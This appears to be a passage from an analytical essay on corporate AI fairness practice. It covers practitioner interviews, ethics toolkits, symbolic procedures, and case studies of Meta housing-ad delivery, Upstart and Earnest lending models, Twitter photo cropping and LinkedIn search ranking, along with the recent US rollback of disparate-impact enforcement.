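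Reorganizations tend to weaken personal influence. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. If the manager who promised to act on a bad result moves to another division, the promise may lapse even though nobody decided to ignore the report. Cutting a responsible-AI team would remove more of these relationships at once. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Metcalf and colleagues followed a team through layoffs, so the effect of cuts on fairness assessments is an inference.

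Relying on individuals also makes it risky for an analyst to report a gap, such as an impact ratio of 0.68, and gives the analyst good reason to hope someone else will. One of Ali's interviewees called it "a risky thing" to argue loudly for slowing a product down. The trust-and-safety worker left a company where he had started its AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch without the seniority or protection to do it. Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalized groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

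### Whose view the interviews give

People who work on responsible AI are heavily overrepresented in this research. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, 15 of the 17 participants had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken tech workers. Only four of Ali's 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

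The specialists' accounts could make companies look better than they are, because a company that employs such specialists probably does more about fairness than one that does not. The accounts could also make companies look worse, because a product team that finds and fixes a gap by itself has no reason to call the specialists, who may therefore see a disproportionate share of the disputes. The specialists may also blame managers for rejecting impractical advice.

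By contrast, a director at a large technology company who worked outside responsible AI told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem close to a launch. Yet academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been unaware of problems that the specialists saw, or his teams may have been handling them without the specialists' knowledge.

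Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. A sample this small, drawn from acquaintances, is little more than anecdotal evidence. But product managers decide how much time a fairness evaluation gets, and a manager who doesn't know the team exists is unlikely to wait for its report.

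The interviews therefore show in detail how companies block or delay a recommendation, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens. That would require a sample of launches, including those where nobody consulted a specialist.

### Toolkits written for the individual engineer

If authority lies with executives and product managers, a toolkit for engineers reaches people who often can't act on what it finds. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied how the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits describes the work and the people who should do it. They chose the 27 from 57 candidates found in 2021, and tried to include only toolkits that people seemed to be using. They counted checklists, worksheets and cards for group discussion as toolkits, as well as software libraries. The sample included Fairlearn and AIF360, and technology companies had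 produced 16 of the 27.

The toolkits' documentation often described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, and urged users to involve people the system might affect. But most of the practical help was for technical work on models. The instructions rarely explained how to find the affected people, or what to do if their wishes conflicted with a manager's. Wong and colleagues conclude that toolkit designers mostly imagined their users as individual technical workers with the power to make the important decisions.

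Some of the advice assumes that employees have this power. Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, is for developers "that have influence over how data science gets done". The design firm IDEO advises in a set of cards that every team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not seem human-centered. Neither idea is much use to an employee whose manager ignores their concerns. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, offered resources for workplace organizing, through which employees can gain influence together.

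The toolkits' documentation also differed in the strength of its claims. According to one toolkit's documentation, its report would rate a model as fair if all the fairness metrics were fair. AIF360's documentation included the caveat that its metrics and algorithms do not capture the full scope of fairness in every situation. A company could more easily quote the first statement to a customer as if it were a certificate.

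Fairlearn calculates differences between groups, but its documentation cannot give users the authority to stop a launch. Wong and colleagues suggest keeping toolkits and adding material that helps practitioners argue for time and resources or act collectively. A library could also prompt users for a threshold and the name of the person who will respond to a bad result before it displays the metric. Users could type anything, but a later reader would at least be able to see if a field had been left empty.

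Wong and colleagues analyzed documents, so they cannot show that the documents changed how anyone worked. An engineer may see fairness as an individual task because the employer assigned it that way, regardless of the toolkit's introduction. The documents could still plausibly have some influence, since practitioners in the sessions Deng observed copied most of their code from tutorials.

### Can a symbolic procedure gain force?

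Employees may be able to use a fairness procedure even if their company adopted it for appearances. Once the company has published a principle, hired a specialist or required a report, they can ask it to act on that commitment. On this view, a report produced for appearances is better than none, because adding a threshold to an existing report is easier than persuading managers to start measuring.

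Some evidence suggests that employees use symbolic commitments in this way. Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, held interviews and workshops with industry practitioners in a range of roles and companies. They found that practitioners' "bridging" work, helping colleagues in different functions work together, often went unrecognized. Practitioners also "piggybacked" fairness efforts on existing initiatives and on their companies' rhetoric. For example, an employee can quote their employer's advertised commitment to inclusion when asking for better test data.

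Fairness work that relies on another program's support is harder to justify when it doesn't serve that program's goals. One of Ali's interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This made cooperation easier, but the approach works best when making a product fairer also makes it better commercially. A fairness gap that affects few customers and costs the company nothing is hard to present as a quality problem.

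A few of Ali's interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of development. If an assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Interviewees thought a checklist could bring in expert reviewers, though they did not expect it to change a product by itself. This kind of procedure makes someone responsible for dealing with a bad result, which most fairness reports do not do. Participants hoped that AI ethics would follow privacy and security, where checks were already more formal. The practitioners who helped design Madaio's fairness checklist had compared fairness to accessibility in the same way.

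The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports that formal procedures have spread since 2023. This is weaker evidence that advocates are gradually gaining influence, because Meyer and Rowan would also expect accepted procedures to spread whether or not they worked.

Procedures can also lose their effect. *Microfoundations of decoupling*, by Vo, Culié and Mounoud, describes a multinational company that adopted knowledge management, a program for sharing what employees know. The researchers observed the company from the inside for four years and interviewed seven of its knowledge managers. The company introduced real tools and practices, but the program became a ceremonial façade. The researchers also object to classifying people in such jobs as "ceremonial props or change agents". Responsible-AI staff may likewise be both, if their employer hired them for show and they still improve some products.

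The history of equal-opportunity offices only partly supports the hope that symbolic measures gain real influence over time. The offices and policies did become more influential, but in court they often helped employers, who could cite them in their defense when an employee sued. The measures that increased the number of women and minority managers were the ones with concrete goals and accountability. By analogy, a fairness report is more likely to lead to action if someone sets a limit and names a person who must respond when a result exceeds it than if the company simply keeps producing the report.

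No study described here followed a fairness procedure from its adoption to the first launch it stopped. Testing the argument would require a company's reports and release decisions over several years, starting before anyone knew whether a bad result would affect a release.

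## Cases in which a measured gap changed a model

Settlements, monitors' reports and company papers sometimes show what a company did after someone measured a gap between groups. Meta, Twitter and LinkedIn each changed how a system treated people. The records on two lenders, Upstart and Earnest, describe new tests and deleted variables but don't give approval rates from before and after. The cases differ more in who could insist on a response than in the metrics involved, most of which a toolkit could compute.

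### Meta's housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of those people are shown it. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics found that the software could produce an audience skewed by race or sex even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. The US housing department investigated. In June 2022 the Justice Department filed a complaint under the Fair Housing Act and a settlement that Meta had already accepted. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also made a more demanding commitment, enforceable in court, to build a new delivery system for housing ads.

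The Variance Reduction System compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who sees this particular ad. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on a screen. If e is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received, and d is its share of the impressions of this ad, then

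variance = ½ × the sum of |e − d| over all groups.

Suppose the eligible shares are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, while the ad's impressions are 9%, 16%, 67% and 8%. The differences are 6, 4, 12 and 2 points. The variance, which here differs from the usual statistical measure, is half their sum, or 12%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12% of all impressions from white users to the other groups.

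Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery works by changing bids. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic auction in which ads compete for each user. An ad's value is its bid times the estimated chance that the user will act on it, plus a quality score. With a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05, a housing ad is worth 0.25 and loses to an ad worth 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the housing ad's value rises to 0.29 and it wins. The software that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but does not receive the user's sex or race. To measure variance, Meta takes sex from people's profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. Errors in these estimates can hide or exaggerate a gap.

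In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the shares of housing ads that had to stay within 10% and 5% variance. The table shows the targets and results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Limit on variance | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
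| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, is the outside reviewer. Meta proposed and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months it recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and in this report its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's procedures on artificial data. It also gives no figure from before the system existed, so its results cannot show how much delivery improved.

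Imana and colleagues made that comparison by buying ads and running each one twice, once labeled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They advertised things like golf, a hair product and a university, because running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was already under 5% without the system in 15 of 18 comparisons.

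Part of the improvement by race comes from the method. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its makeup from the average audience of the ads with the system on, and those ads' audiences will be close to their own average. But the audiences also changed. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more for each person reached. The settlement sets no target for how many people an ad reaches, so Meta could meet every target while fewer people of any race saw a housing ad.

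The metric also counts impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman is perfectly balanced. Each ad above the minimum size counts equally, so Meta could in principle leave its largest campaigns skewed. One of the targets for race permits exempting the largest 19% of ads. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculate that this would exempt 79% of impressions, though they do not show that Meta exempted its largest ads.

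According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to run through June 27, 2026. After that date, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report on them. The public figures came from those required reports, so outsiders will now find it harder to tell whether Meta meets the targets.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart runs a platform for loans funded by banks and investors. Its model estimates how likely applicants are to default or repay early. In February 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm could test the model and publish recommendations,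 but Upstart decided whether to adopt them.

Upstart made the clearest change to its model before the monitor tested anything, after outside criticism based on a measurement that Upstart rejected. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group have the same average income as other colleges. If a minority-serving college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall.

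(Upstart's definition actually covers any college where 80% of students share a racial group, which differs from the federal definition of a minority-serving institution.)

The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. A ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, called for further investigation if the difference was also statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in data from 2021 and again in early 2022, though the public reports omit the exact figures. The ratios for women and the other racial groups tested did not fall below 0.90.

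Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can defend a model with such a gap if the model serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. A measured gap can therefore lead to a different model when the lender searches for an alternative.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains how the search worked. The monitor's team trained many versions of the model, leaving out different combinations of variables and changing the training settings. It calculated each version's prediction error and approval ratios. It ruled out versions that lost too much accuracy, created a significant gap for another group, or predicted risk meaningfully less well for a different protected group. The monitor would recommend a remaining version if it reduced the gap for Black applicants.

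Two versions stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model because more people would have taken loans. The expected loss would have fallen on the banks and investors whose money Upstart depends on. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false, and they leave out good borrowers whom that model rejects. The monitor thought Model 2 was probably viable and would not have recommended Model 4. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor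 instead recommended using the search method for future versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Both tested models by splitting past loans into portions, training on all but one and measuring the error on the one left out. The same test results can support opposite conclusions about whether a model is accurate enough.

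| Prediction error on each portion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 505 | 526 | 495 | 515 | 505 |

The monitor asked how much the existing model's average might vary by chance. Here the average's standard error is about 7 points, which gives a range of 493 to 507. The alternative's 505 is inside that range, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart compared the two models on each portion. The alternative is worse on every portion, by 4 to 6 points, so Upstart would reject it.

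Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the alternative is really less accurate. But the law asks whether the alternative can still serve the lender's purpose, and a small, real loss may not matter to that purpose. In one of the monitor's experiments, an alternative had an error 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points higher on later loans. (The team had used data that included those later loans to choose the alternative's variables, which may have helped it.)

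The monitor's range is a poor measure of what matters because it narrows as a company tests more. With Upstart's usual 15 or more measurements instead of five, the allowance would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5 without any change in the business. Upstart's rule could, with enough data, reject an alternative over a loss too small for any investor to notice. Some lenders avoid both problems by setting a limit beforehand, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure. This is often the same drop they would tolerate before rebuilding a model.

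The dispute matters because developers have already tuned the existing model for accuracy, so a fairer version will often be slightly less accurate. If a lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it will rarely adopt a fairer model. The monitor warned that even an elaborate testing procedure could then become "window-dressing".

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It improved the tests for disparities that it runs before each model update, and it searches for alternative models when a significant ratio falls below 0.90. It has developed a newer search method, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back into training, but planned to use it for approvals only when the ratio was below 0.80, citing cost. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this before its work ended in March 2024.

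### Earnest and the federal retreat

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement with the state attorney general's office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate rule automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card. Earnest denied the allegations.

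The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, bans both practices and a variable based on college rankings. According to the same document, Earnest had already dropped the default rate in September 2017 and the immigration rule in June 2023. The settlement therefore cannot have caused those two changes, but it stops Earnest from reversing them.

Most of the new duties concern testing. Earnest must test its lending models every year and after events such as a model update, keep the results for each model, and appoint an oversight team whose chair is responsible for the tests. If its first review finds that it is not complying, it has 90 days to start correcting the problem. New York's hiring law does not require such action. But the Massachusetts settlement sets no limit for an approval ratio and no rule on how much accuracy Earnest must give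 up, so it does not resolve the question on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed. Earnest reports to the attorney general, and the settlement does not require it to publish the results.

Lenders now face less risk of federal enforcement over disparate impact. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, removed the regulation's "effects test" for practices that cause unintended disparities. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the NCLC, a consumer group that opposes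 the removal. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the new rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. But the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover student loans or ordinary personal loans, so pressure on lenders like Upstart and Earnest will come mainly from states and private lawsuits. Even state cases could become harder. Massachusetts based part of its case against Earnest on the federal lending law, which the CFPB now reads as allowing unintended disparities.

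Courts may reject that reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging a new disparate impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A similar argument could threaten the search for alternatives, because a lender that picks Model 2 for approving more Black applicants has considered race when choosing the model, even though the model does not use any applicant's race.

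### Twitter stops choosing the crop

Twitter changed how it displayed photos without an order from a court or regulator. Starting in 2018, it used a model to predict where people would look first in a photo, and cropped previews around that point. In September 2020, users posted tall images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and complained that the preview kept showing the white face.

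Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested the company's image-cropping model on pairs of celebrity photos in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Twitter reported an 8% difference from demographic parity in favor of women over men and a 4% difference in favor of white people over Black people. The difference was 7% between white and Black women but only 2% between white and Black men, so a test by race alone would have understated the problem for Black women. Because the celebrity photos had known labels, Twitter did not have to collect data on its users' race.

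In October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping, while saying that its analyses up to then had not found racial or gender bias. In May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, and said that people were better placed than an algorithm to decide how to crop a picture. Public complaint probably started the change, and the later measurements of the gap gave Twitter a stronger reason to finish it.

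The researchers argued that metrics could not capture all the harm of a demeaning crop and that users should have a say in how a photo represents them. They did not base their case on the size of the gaps. That August, Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms in the cropping model. The winning entry showed that the model tended to favor faces edited to look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Twitter's internal test had not compared faces by age or weight.

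### LinkedIn reorders its search results

LinkedIn's program was voluntary and had a numerical goal from the start. Its Recruiter product ranks candidates for employers, who often look only at the top of the list. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), by Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi of LinkedIn, describes how the company made those rankings reflect the gender mix of the people who matched a search.

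If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the method puts at least two women in the top five and at least four in the top ten. It keeps the candidates of each gender in order of their original scores. When LinkedIn compared the new ranking with the old one in live use, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant effect on business metrics. The company then introduced the new ranking for all Recruiter users.

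The gain in representation is partly automatic, because the method enforces the same property that the metric measures. The business metrics did not worsen, which is a more informative result. Representation is judged against the pool of candidates who match the search, whatever its makeup. If an employer searches for engineers from a company where 10% of engineers are women, a top ten with one woman counts as representative. The published results cover gender but not race, and they do not show whether employers hired more women.

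### Which conditions mattered?

| | Outside compulsion | Target fixed in advance | Group data | Named owner | Cheap fix | Repeated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Court-enforced settlement | Yes | Sex reported, race estimated | Outside reviewer for the checks | No | Every four months |
| Upstart | Public pressure and a monitor | For the gap, but not for accuracy | Estimated | Monitor, until 2024 | Disputed | At each model update |
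| Earnest | State settlement | No | Unspecified | Chair of oversight team | Yes, for the banned variables | Yearly |
| Twitter | Public complaint only | No | Labeled celebrity photos | Research team for the test | Yes | More than one analysis |
| LinkedIn | None | Yes | Gender only | Product's own engineers | Yes | Live comparison before release |

Twitter and LinkedIn acted without being forced to, but Twitter could simply show the whole photo, and LinkedIn could reorder a list without hurting its business metrics. Under a court-approved settlement, Meta built a system that raised its advertisers' costs. Nobody could order Upstart to act, and it declined the recommendation that might have reduced its investors' profits. Outside pressure may therefore matter most when the fix is expensive for advertisers, investors or others the company needs to please.

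Meta and Upstart worked around the lack of data on race by using estimates, and Twitter did so by testing another set of faces. Ownership is the hardest condition to judge because the records list reviewers and researchers, but seldom the manager who approved the change or could have refused it.

Five cases cannot establish which of these conditions made the difference, and collecting more success stories might not help. Suppose 40 companies set a target before measuring a gap and 40 do not, and ten in each group then change a model, so the target made no difference. Companies that met a target have a good result to announce, so eight of those ten publish their story, compared with two of the other ten. A reader would find ten successes, eight of them with a target, and could easily conclude that targets work. The 60 companies that changed nothing would be missing from the record, since few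 companies announce that they found a gap and left it in place.

The conditions also tend to occur together. The Meta settlement introduced court oversight, a numerical target, an outside reviewer and a reporting schedule at almost the same time, so its results cannot show which of them Meta responded to.

A comparison within Meta avoids some of these problems. The company voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues also ran their hair product ad labeled as a job ad and as a credit ad. Under these labels, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the 60–65% without the system than to the 43–44% under the housing label. Differences between companies cannot explain the result, because the company and the ad were the same, and Meta says the system was too. The experiment used one ad and three audiences, and it cannot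 separate the effect of the legal duty from that of the numerical target. But it gives some idea of what could happen to housing ads now that Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets.
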